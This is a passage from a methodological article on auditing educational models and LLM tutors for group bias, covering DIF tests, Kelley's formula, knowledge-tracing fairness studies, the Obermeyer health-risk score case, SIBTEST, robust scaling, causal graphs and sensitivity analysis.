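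An auditor who matches learners on the rating finds an odds ratio of exactly 1 in both bands, and more data would not change that. Matching on true skill shows that skilled focal learners receive the offer less often than skilled reference learners, at 62% (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%) compared with 74% (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%). The focal group therefore receives 60 fewer offers, and the whole shortfall is among its skilled learners.

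Group membership affects the offer only through the rating, so comparing learners with the same rating removes the effect the auditor is looking for. A study of pay discrimination has the same problem if it compares men and women only within the same rank at a company that also discriminates in promotions.

Matching on the rating can even reverse the result. The learners rated not ready include 150 skilled focal learners out of 600 (25%), but only 50 skilled reference learners out of 500 (10%). Suppose the tutor's offers also depend on the work itself, so that 40% of the skilled learners in this band and 20% of the unskilled ones are offered advanced work. Then 25% of the focal learners in the band get the offer, compared with 22% of the reference learners, which looks like a small preference for the focal group. Over both bands, however, 68% of skilled focal learners get the offer, compared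 with 76% of skilled reference learners.

### Why each stage needs its own test

In the original version of the tutor, the gap among skilled learners is the product of two differences:

gap in offers = (0.80 − 0.20) × (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.12.

The first difference shows how strongly the offer depends on the rating, and the second shows how much the rating depends on the group. A test of the offer at equal ratings checks only whether the second stage adds bias of its own, and measures neither difference. The result is still useful because it shows a developer that the fault lies in the rating.

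To find that fault, the auditor has to treat the rating as a decision and compare it between groups at equal true skill. For skilled learners, the odds of being rated ready are 9 to 1 in the reference group and 7 to 3 in the focal group, an odds ratio of 3.86. The auditor should also test the final offer at equal skill, since biases at the two stages could add up or cancel out. Here too, the auditor should show the results separately for each skill level, because pooling skilled and unskilled learners gives a Mantel-Haenszel ratio of only 1.34 and an MH D-DIF of −0.69, which ETS would put in category A.

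A biased rating does little harm if the tutor ignores it. If the tutor offered advanced work to half of all learners regardless of the rating, the first difference and the gap would both be zero. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) found that 20 of 88 studies of LLM tutoring included an explicit estimate of the learner's state, and that 14 of those 20 used it to choose what the tutor did next. They argue that researchers should check the links between stages as well as the stages.

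An auditor can check whether the tutor's estimate of a learner affects its decisions by giving it the same conversation twice, once with the learner rated ready and once not ready. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment by Borchers and Shou, who took 75 scenarios from a real tutoring system and removed one piece of information at a time, such as the list of skills involved or the student's wrong steps. The responses of GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models changed detectably only when the wrong steps were missing. In tutors like these, a biased list of mastered skills might have had little effect, but a biased reading of the student's errors could have had a large one. Newer models may use more of the information.

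### How random error makes a fair decision look biased

The constructed tutor made more mistakes about one group than the other. Even if the errors are random and equally large for everyone, matching on an imperfect score can mislead. Let a learner's observed score X be the sum of true ability T and a random error. The reliability of the score is the share of its variance that comes from true ability:

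ρ = Var(T) / Var(X).

The best straight-line prediction of T from X has the slope Cov(T, X) / Var(X). Because the error is unrelated to ability, Cov(T, X) equals Var(T), so the slope is ρ. The line passes through the group's average, μ, which gives

expected T = μ + ρ(X − μ) = ρX + (1 − ρ)μ.

This is Kelley's formula, which also showed why a label can be informative when a student's record is empty. Suppose the reliability is 0.8 and the group averages are 60 and 50. Among learners who score 55, the expected true ability is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 60 = 56 in the reference group and 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 50 = 54 in the focal group. A reference learner with a 55 is below the group's average and has more likely had bad luck, while a focal learner with the same score is above average and has more likely had good luck. At every score the difference is

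(1 − ρ)(μ₁ − μ₂) = 0.2 × 10 = 2 points.

A two-point gap in true ability between groups with the same score can have a large effect on a DIF test. Suppose a tutor offers advanced work only to learners whose true ability is above 55, and to all of them. If true ability follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 in each group, the true abilities of learners in the same group with the same score have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2) = 4.5. Among those who score 55, the tutor makes the offer to 59% of reference learners and 41% of focal learners. The odds ratio is about 2.0, large enough for category C, even though the tutor treats equally able learners identically. The effect is smaller when the decision depends less sharply on ability. For example, if each point of true ability raises the log-odds of an offer by 0.1, the odds ratio is about 1.2.

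If reliability is the same in both groups, the false signal always looks like a bias against the group with the lower average. It can hide a real bias in that group's favour.

Unequal reliability instead makes a fair decision look like nonuniform DIF. If both groups average 50 but the reliability is 0.8 in one and 0.6 in the other, learners who score 70 have expected abilities of 66 and 62, while those who score 30 have 34 and 38. Reliability could differ in this way if one group has done fewer exercises, so the software has less data on its members.

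A developer might have the tutor report Kelley's estimate instead of the raw score, so that the same estimate means the same expected ability in both groups. But equally able learners would then receive different estimates because of their group. Two learners with a true ability of 55 both score 55 on average, but their estimates would average 56 in the reference group and 54 in the focal group. In this model, avoiding both problems requires a perfectly reliable score or groups with the same average ability. An LLM that has learned group averages from its training data may produce estimates of this kind without being asked. An audit that matched on those estimates would miss the gap between equally able learners, as happened with the ready and not-ready ratings.

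### Mastery estimates in tutoring software

Most of the evidence on whether such estimates serve groups equally comes from knowledge tracing, the method by which tutoring software estimates from a learner's past answers whether they have mastered a skill. The classic version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, dates from the 1990s. It assumes that a learner either knows a skill or doesn't, and it uses four probabilities: that the learner knew the skill at the start, that they learn it during an exercise (t), that they guess correctly without knowing it (g), and that they slip despite knowing it (s). If L is the current probability that the learner knows the skill, a correct answer changes it to

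L′ = L(1 − s) / [L(1 − s) + (1 − L)g].

The software then adds (1 − L′)t for the chance that the learner has just learned the skill. It usually counts the skill as mastered and stops practice once the probability reaches 95%.

Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, simulated what happens when one set of probabilities is used for every learner. Slow learners had a 5% chance of learning the skill in each exercise and fast learners had a 30% chance, but the two groups were otherwise identical. A single model fitted to a mixture of both groups estimated the chance at 9.6%.

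If we apply the formula to their figures, the shared model gives a learner who answers four questions correctly in a row a 97% probability of knowing the skill, so the software declares mastery. With the correct figures for each type of learner, the probability is 99% for a fast learner but only 84% for a slow one, whose correct answers are more likely to have been guesses.

The table shows how many simulated learners had not learned the skill when the software declared mastery.

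| Rule for declaring mastery | Slow learners | Fast learners |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| The correct model for each type | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Three correct answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% |
| Five correct answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% |

An audit that matched learners on the software's estimate could never detect this gap. The software moves learners on only when its estimate reaches 95%, so learners with the same estimate always receive the same decision.

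Separate models did not help when the models were wrong about how people learn. In a second simulation, learners improved gradually, but the models assumed that they switch from not knowing to knowing. When the software declared mastery, slow learners had a 49% chance of answering the next question correctly, compared with 60% for fast learners. With a separate model for each type of learner, the figures were 45% and 56%. Doroudi and Brunskill still consider knowledge tracing much fairer than giving everyone the same amount of practice. To make the gap as small as the one in the first row of the table, a fixed schedule would have had to give each student about 46 unnecessary exercises.

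The simulation compared slow and fast learners rather than demographic groups, but data from real students show a similar pattern. Stinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, studied 8,549 students who used MATHia, a mathematics tutoring program common in American schools. They compared the quarter of students with the weakest estimated reading skills with the rest. In the first of two school years, the weaker readers answered 68.7% of questions correctly at the first attempt, while the model predicted 70.8%. The other students answered 77.6% correctly, while the model predicted 75.2%. The errors in the second year were smaller but in the same directions.

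The typical size of the errors did not differ significantly between the groups, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the difference in their direction. The software overestimated weaker readers and underestimated the others, as one would expect from a model that does not account for reading ability and pulls uncertain estimates towards a common average. The reading involved may also make some mathematics questions harder, like the medical vocabulary in the homeostasis item. For one skill involving exponents, the groups' predicted success rates differed by 26 percentage points, but this gap is not adjusted for ability and may be mostly impact (a real difference in ability).

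Zambrano, Zhang and Baker (2024), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors*, studied the same software and reached the more favourable conclusion that the model performs almost equally well for every group. They used data from 5,856 students and measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC was 0.783 for economically disadvantaged students and 0.779 for the others, and 0.790 for English learners and 0.780 for the rest.

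This does not contradict the results on reading, because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks answers within each group. If the software added five percentage points to every prediction for English learners, their AUC would stay the same, but they would reach the mastery threshold too early. An auditor therefore also needs to compare the average prediction with the actual success rate in each group.

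More recent models replace the four probabilities with a neural network. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 15.9 million answers to mathematics questions from Eedi, an online learning platform. The models' AUC was 1.8 to 2.3 percentage points lower for pupils eligible for free school meals or similar support in the UK than for other pupils. The gap was largest for AKT, the most accurate model. Removing AKT's separate difficulty estimate for each question eliminated both its extra accuracy and its extra gap. Two standard methods of reducing bias during training barely changed the gap when they preserved accuracy.

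AKT's overall AUC was about 4 points higher than the next-best model's, while the AUC gap between disadvantaged pupils and others widened by only half a point. Predictions for disadvantaged pupils therefore probably improved too, though less than for others, so Dang and colleagues probably overstate the problem when they write that these pupils "pay part of the bill" for AKT's accuracy. A lower AUC for one group is also weak evidence of unfair decisions, because AUC can be lower simply because the group's members vary less in their chances of success. Dang and colleagues do not claim to have shown harm to pupils, which would require a study of the decisions themselves.

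Forcing the groups' average estimates to be equal can make matters worse. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, point out that if one group really is behind, a model that predicts equal averages will on average overestimate that group's ability. A tutor that relies on the model will then offer those students less help, give them exercises that are too hard and stop their practice too early.

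Whether an overestimate or an underestimate of ability harms a learner depends on the decision. The constructed tutor underestimated skilled focal learners and withheld advanced work from them. Knowledge tracing overestimated slow learners and weaker readers, who may then get less practice than they need. A school that uses one estimate to assign both advanced work and practice could disadvantage different students in each case, so an audit should report the direction of the estimate's errors.

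### Whether LLMs estimate ability equally well for every group

Most tests of how well LLMs judge a learner's knowledge have compared them with specialised models. Hooshyar and colleagues had Llama 3 8B, a small and now old model, predict whether students would get the next step right. A neural knowledge-tracing model had an AUC of 0.83, and the LLM remained about 6% below it even after training on the same task. The LLM made larger errors early in a sequence of exercises and sometimes lowered its estimate of mastery when it should have raised it. Abboud (2026) likewise found in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* that specialised models predicted students' answers better than several LLMs and cost far less.

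Other researchers are improving the estimates. *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (2026) estimates mastery from a tutoring conversation and accounts for the difficulty of each question, since even a strong student may fail a very hard one. *Fair When Sparse, Accurate When Rich* addresses fairness, but between learners at early and late stages rather than between demographic groups.

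No published study seems to have tested whether an LLM gives equally skilled learners from different groups the same estimate of ability. The closest study, *Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026), tests two stages much like those of the constructed tutor. Four LLMs, including GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, received profiles of 100 invented students from India and 100 from the United States. In one task, the model chose which of five difficulty levels suited the student. In the other, it explained a problem to the student, and the researchers measured the explanation with readability formulas, which convert features such as sentence and word length into a school grade level.

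Income affected both tasks. Qwen had the largest difference in chosen difficulty between high-income and low-income students, at 0.81 standard deviations. GPT-4o mini's explanations of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam were 0.43 grade levels more complex for high-income than for low-income Indian students. The gap was 0.61 grade levels for the American profiles. Caste and race had no significant effect in most conditions.

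The models explained the same problems to every student, so the gap in the explanations did not depend on the difficulty level chosen in the other task. A real tutor might choose a level first and then explain a problem at that level. If an auditor then compared only explanations at the same chosen level, the comparison would miss the effect of income on the choice of level.

None of the profiles contained any test results or schoolwork. In terms of Kelley's formula, the reliability of the record was zero, so the study shows the models' assumptions about a student without evidence, but not how much those assumptions would change if the student's answers were included. Readability is also an imperfect measure of the teaching, because a short, plain explanation can contain the same mathematics as a complicated one. In one pair of explanations that Gupta and colleagues print, however, the simpler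 version used so much of its limited length on basic definitions that it stopped before solving the problem.

To test the estimates properly, an auditor would give an LLM real learners' answers, ask it to estimate each learner's skill, and compare the estimates for learners from different groups who scored the same on a separate test.

### A bias that all decisions share

If a tutor makes many decisions about each learner, the auditor could treat those decisions as items instead of using a separate test. An item response model would estimate θ from all the decisions and check each one for DIF. But this fails if the tutor is biased in the same way in every decision.

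Take the Rasch model, and let G be 1 for focal learners and 0 for reference learners. Suppose the tutor lowers the log-odds of every favourable decision by δ for focal learners. For learner i and decision j, the log-odds are then

θᵢ − bⱼ − δGᵢ.

Now define a new trait, θ*ᵢ = θᵢ − δGᵢ. The same log-odds become

θ*ᵢ − bⱼ.

The group term has disappeared, so the biased tutor produces exactly the same probabilities as a fair tutor whose focal learners are less able by δ. Because the analysis uses only the decisions, it cannot distinguish the two tutors at any sample size. It will show no DIF and a lower average trait in the focal group. With a δ of 0.5, a focal learner whose ability matches the difficulty of a decision has a 38% chance of a favourable result instead of 50%, and the analysis attributes the whole difference to ability.

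If the tutor is biased in most but not all decisions, the analysis can flag the wrong decision. In this example, the auditor uses the first three decisions as anchors.

| Decision | Real bias against the focal group | DIF that the analysis finds |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced reading | 0.5 | 0 |
| Advanced mathematics | 0.5 | 0 |
| Research project | 0.5 | 0 |
| Science club | 0 | 0.5 in favour of the focal group |

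The only fair decision appears to be biased, and a school that "corrected" it would make the tutor unfair in all four.

DIF is therefore always relative to the other items, as Bechger and Maris argue in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning* (2015). The responses determine only how much more difficult one item is for a group than another, not how difficult either item is by itself. If two decisions have the same bias δ, it cancels out when the auditor subtracts one difficulty from the other. Bechger and Maris define DIF for pairs of items instead of single items for this reason.

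A shared bias may be partly detectable if the decisions differ in discrimination. A shift of 0.5 in log-odds corresponds to 0.5 units of the trait when the discrimination is 1 but 0.25 units when it is 2, so a single change in the trait cannot account for both shifts. The analysis could then flag one or both decisions, but it would still underestimate the total bias.

Testing programmes have some protection against this, because many people write and review the questions and are unlikely to introduce the same bias into every one. With an LLM tutor, one model makes every decision, often with the same description of the learner in its context. If the model underestimates a learner because of their dialect or family income, the error could affect all its decisions. In the counselling audit, for example, low-income students scored below the control in both graduation planning and college counselling.

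Using a different model to estimate ability might not help, because it may have learned the same associations from similar training data. Human scores can share the bias too. Tay, Woo and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias* that the "ground truth", the data researchers treat as correct, may not be equivalent across groups. An auditor therefore needs a measure of skill that does not come from the tutor, and a reason to believe it works equally well for both groups.

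## A health-risk score checked against an outside measure, and how to do the same for learners

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial risk score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. The researchers discovered its bias by comparing it with how ill the patients were, which its designers had not trained it to predict.

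### Equal scores, unequal illness

The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's medical costs in the next year, and did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

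At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. A count of diagnoses can miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor, but Obermeyer and colleagues also compared clinical measurements and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

Costs showed almost no such gap. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 in the following year and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to barriers to care and to differences in how doctors and Black patients interact. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated Black patients' need.

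### Why a check on enrolment would have found nothing

An auditor without the health data might have asked whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally likely to enter the programme. For automatic identification, they necessarily were, because the hospital identified everyone above the threshold.

Doctors' decisions also pass this check. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated race-blind enrolment by keeping the real enrolment rate at each percentile of the score and drawing patients at random within it, which gave 18.3%. By a rough calculation, the difference corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.06 in Black patients' favour, well within ETS category A. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.83, which is hard to reconcile with its standard errors of 0.3 points, but the difference is small either way.)

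When the simulation instead chose the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each percentile, 26.9% of those enrolled were Black. Because the bias was in the score, matching patients on the score concealed it. Matching learners on a tutor's own rating conceals bias in that rating in the same way.

### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, without race, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

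| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. But that group accounted for less of the total spending, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money.

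The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some of that improvement is unsurprising because the new target included health, which the test also measured.

Within days of the study, in October 2019, New York regulators called on UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum business made the software, to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. The company defended the product, Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reports. In December, two senators asked two federal agencies and five insurers what they were doing about biased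 algorithms.

Researchers have continued to use the data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method called AEquity for choosing the least biased target, and reports that it worked with only 1,024 patients. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) studied which inputs a model should have when its target is a proxy. They proved that an extra input can improve predictions of the proxy while worsening predictions of the real outcome.

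Their main example is arrests as a proxy for crime, but the argument also applies to schools. Suppose a model predicts misconduct from disciplinary referrals, and two learners have three referrals each. One attends a strict school, where minor offences lead to referrals, so this learner has probably behaved better than the other. Yet a model that includes the school as an input will predict more future referrals for this learner, and a teacher who reads the prediction as a forecast of behaviour will be misled.

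### An outside criterion for learners

For a tutor or placement model, the equivalent of the illness data is an outside criterion, meaning a measure of skill that the model did not produce. It is easy to choose one that does not work equally well for both groups, because even a real, independently recorded outcome such as cost can have this problem. Past placements resemble cost because they record what schools gave learners, which may differ from what the learners needed.

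One option is to use blind marks, which a teacher gives without seeing the learner's name or group, or the model's output. The learner's file then can't influence the mark, but the marker may still guess the learner's background from the writing. For a mathematics placement, short problems with right or wrong answers leave less room for such guesses than written explanations do.

Later exams avoid the marker's impression of coursework, but the decision being audited can affect them. A learner who gets into the advanced course may do better on next year's exam because of the course, so matching on that exam would compare learners partly on the result of the decision. Obermeyer and colleagues had the same worry, because the care programme could have improved its patients' health, and they ran several checks to rule out a large effect. A school can avoid the problem by collecting the model's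 recommendations for a term without acting on them, then comparing them with the end-of-term exam results.

### Correcting for random error

Even an unbiased exam has random error, which can make a fair decision look biased when the groups have different average abilities. Brunner and Austin (2009), in *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression*, describe the same problem for regression in general. The Simultaneous Item Bias Test (SIBTEST), which Shealy and Stout (1991) introduced in *A Procedure to Detect Item Bias Present Simultaneously in Several Items*, includes a correction for it. Applied to a tutor's offers of advanced work, the procedure is as follows:

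1. At each exam score, calculate the share of each group that received the offer.
2. Estimate the average true ability of each group's members at that score with Kelley's formula, using the exam's reliability and the group's own average.
3. Take the midpoint of the two estimates.
4. Adjust each group's share to what it would be at the midpoint, judging the slope from the neighbouring scores.
5. Average the adjusted gaps, weighting each score by its number of focal learners.

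In the earlier example of a fair tutor, learners who scored 55 had an expected true ability of 56 in the reference group and 54 in the focal group, and the tutor made the offer to 59% and 41% of them, respectively. Around this score, the share who get the offer rises by almost 9 percentage points for each point of true ability. Adjusting both groups to the midpoint of 55 brings both shares to 50%, which removes the false gap.

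The correction assumes that the errors are random. Suppose the exam also understates every focal learner's ability by 4 points, perhaps because of difficult wording, so the focal group's average score is 46 instead of 50. A focal learner who scores 55 would have scored 59 without the bias and has an expected true ability of 57.2. Kelley's formula, applied to the biased scores, gives 53.2. At equal raw scores, focal learners are on average 1.2 points more able than reference learners, but at equal corrected scores they are 4 points more able. The random error had been offsetting part of the bias, so correcting only the random error makes the comparison worse.

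Shealy and Stout's procedure needs a "valid subtest", a set of questions that measure only the intended ability. They write that the choice of these questions must rest mainly on expert opinion or on data at least partly from outside the test. In an audit of a tutor, an outside exam can provide such data.

SIBTEST can also test several decisions together, which helps when a tutor is slightly biased in many of them. Suppose ten decisions each have a gap of 2 percentage points, with 500 learners per group and offer rates near 50%. Each gap alone is about 0.6 standard errors from zero. If the decisions are independent among equally skilled learners, the gap in the total number of offers is 2 standard errors from zero. Decisions by the same model are probably correlated, which would reduce this gain.

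An auditor who prefers the Mantel-Haenszel procedure or logistic regression can add the same correction. DeMars (2009), in *Modification of the Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression DIF procedures*, found that the correction effectively reduced false alarms for uniform DIF, but not in the logistic regression test for nonuniform DIF. *Evaluation of the CATSIB DIF Procedure in a Pretest Setting* describes a version for adaptive tests, where people answer different questions, so it matches them on estimated ability. This version may also suit tutoring software, which gives learners different exercises, but only if the errors in the ability estimates are random.

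### Removing biased questions from the matching score

If some of the exam's questions are biased, an auditor can repeat the ETS refinement of the matching score until the set of remaining questions stops changing. Psychometricians call this purification. However, in each round the auditor tests the questions against a score that may still include biased ones. In their review of DIF methods, Wallin and Huang (2026) caution that the final set can still be biased.

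Halpin (2022), in *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling*, notes that purification produces too many false flags when a moderate share of the questions, such as a quarter, are biased in the same direction. His alternative doesn't require the analyst to choose anchors. For each question, it calculates a shift, which is the focal group's intercept minus the reference group's, divided by the question's discrimination. If no question has DIF, the shifts differ only by chance, because they reflect only the groups' difference in ability. A biased question is an outlier, so the method estimates the common shift by giving less weight to questions far from it and none to those further away than chance would explain.

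An example from Wallin and Huang shows why the choice of estimate matters. Five questions have the same discrimination, the groups are equally able, and the shifts are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. Using the fifth question as the anchor would make the three fair questions appear biased by −0.8. Using the average shift of 0.28 as the zero would also make them appear biased. The median shift is 0, so using it would correctly show no bias in those three questions.

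But if one more question had a shift of 0.6, the median would be 0.6 and the two remaining fair questions would look biased. Halpin's estimator has a similar limit. Its error stays bounded as long as fewer than half of the questions have DIF, but he calls this guarantee quite weak, so he supplements it with simulations. On a 40-question exam with 12 wordy questions that disadvantage second-language learners, purification could go wrong while robust scaling would have a reasonable chance of working, but neither method would be reliable if there were 25 such questions.

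*Differential test functioning via robust scaling* (Halpin, 2024) also compares the gap in ability between groups, estimated from all questions, with the robust estimate of that gap. In the five-question example, the simple average and the median differ by 0.28, which is how much the two biased questions distort the apparent gap. This comparison may be more useful to a school than a list of flagged questions, because it shows whether the exam as a whole is a fair matching variable.

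Robust scaling is a poor choice for a tutor's own decisions if one model makes all of them. Three of the four decisions in the earlier tutor example had the same bias, so the median would reflect that bias and the method would flag the only fair decision.

### Changed labels and causal graphs

An auditor can test a model by changing the label on an otherwise identical file. This requires no measure of ability, but it misses any influence the attribute has through the learner's own work. A causal graph, which shows each variable as a point and each direct effect as an arrow, helps the auditor see which routes of influence a test covers.

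Suk and Lyu applied such graphs to test questions in *Rethinking Item Fairness Using Single World Intervention Graphs*. They define causal DIF as the difference in how an item functions between two hypothetical worlds, one where people were assigned to one group and one where they were assigned to another. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (Suk, 2026) classifies the path from group through ability to the response as permissible, because ability is a legitimate reason for a different answer, and the direct path from group to response as unfair.

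For a mathematics tutor, an auditor might draw these paths from a learner's first language to an offer of advanced work:

- First language → earlier teaching → mathematical skill → offer. This path is permissible, although the school may want to address the unequal teaching.
- First language → wording of the answers → tutor's rating → offer. This path is unfair if the wording does not affect the mathematics.
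- First language → label in the file → tutor's rating → offer. This path is unfair too.

The auditor may hold skill fixed but not the rating, because both unfair paths run through the rating. Rewriting the same answer in different language tests the second path, and changing the label tests the third.

People disagree about whether group membership can be a cause, since nobody can assign a person a different race or first language. Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, avoid the question by dividing membership into parts that someone could change. One of their examples is a New York algebra question that requires students to know how many wheels bicycles and tricycles have. Being an English learner involves both knowing fewer English words, which affects the answer directly, and understanding less of what the teacher says, which affects how much algebra the student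 has learned. Asking what would happen if only the vocabulary changed is clearer than asking what would happen if the student were a native speaker, and it suggests stating the number of wheels as a remedy.

The graph is an assumption. If the auditor leaves out a path, or wrongly treats one as permissible, the analysis will be wrong even with unlimited data. Suk acknowledges that deciding which paths are permissible takes both knowledge of the subject and a value judgement. For instance, if the tutor taught writing instead of mathematics, some features of the wording would be part of the skill being taught.

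### How much bias a clean result could hide

An auditor often has only one imperfect exam and no way to prove that it is fair. It is still possible to calculate how unfair it would have to be to change the conclusion. Take the regression from the retention study without the interaction term, where G is 1 for focal learners:

logit P(D = 1) = α0 + α1W + α2G.

Suppose the matching variable understates the true ability T of every focal learner by b, so that W = T − bG. Substituting this into the regression gives

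logit P(D = 1) = α0 + α1T + (α2 − α1b)G.

The group effect at equal true ability is therefore α2 − α1b. If the log-odds of an offer rise by 1 for each standard deviation of ability (α1 = 1), b is 0.4 standard deviations, and the audit finds no group effect (α2 = 0), the real effect is −0.4, an odds ratio of 0.67. A focal learner then has a 40% chance of an offer where an equally able reference learner has 50%.

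The table gives the odds ratios that a clean audit would hide for other values.

| Understatement of focal learners, b | α1 = 1 | α1 = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

An unfair matching variable can hide more harm when the decision depends more strongly on ability. More decisions from the tutor would not help to determine b, just as they would not help to determine a bias that all decisions share.

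The calculation can also be reversed to find how large an error in the exam would explain the whole gap. In the mathematics placement, the odds ratio of 1.86 in the reference group's favour gives an α2 of −0.62, and α1 is about 1.07 per standard deviation of the banded exam scores. Dividing 0.62 by 1.07 shows that the exam would have to overstate focal learners' ability by about 0.6 standard deviations. A school could ask its mathematics teachers whether an error of that size and direction is plausible.

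Better still, the auditor can estimate b by giving a sample of learners a more careful test. With 100 learners per group and a within-group standard deviation of 0.6 for the difference between the two scores, the standard error of b is 0.6 × √(2/100) = 0.085. An estimate of 0.4 would have a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.57, and the hidden odds ratio would lie between 0.79 and 0.57, ignoring the uncertainty in α1 and α2. The same 200 learners would be too few to test the decisions directly, because a simple comparison of 50% with 40% would be significant only about 30% of the time.

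The formula leaves out random error, so the auditor should apply SIBTEST's correction first. It also assumes that b is the same at every level of ability. If the exam understates the ability of only the strongest focal learners, the auditor needs a separate value of b for them.

The repairs address different failures, and an audit may need several of them.

| Failure | Repair | What the repair assumes |
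|---|---|---|
| The model's own estimate of ability is biased | Match on an outside criterion, such as blind marks or an exam | The criterion works equally well for both groups, and the decision has not affected it |
| The matching score has random error and the groups differ in average ability | SIBTEST's regression correction | The errors are random, and the reliability estimate is good |
| A few questions in the matching exam are biased | Purification | Well under a quarter of the questions are biased in the same direction |
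| A larger minority of the questions are biased | Robust scaling | Fewer than half of the questions have DIF |
| All the decisions or questions share a bias | An outside criterion, or the sensitivity calculation if there is none | The criterion is fair, or someone can give a plausible range for b |
| No measure of ability is available | Changed labels | The label carries the group's influence, and the learner's own work does not |
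| It is unclear what the auditor may hold fixed | A causal graph | The graph includes every important path, and people accept its judgement of which are permissible |
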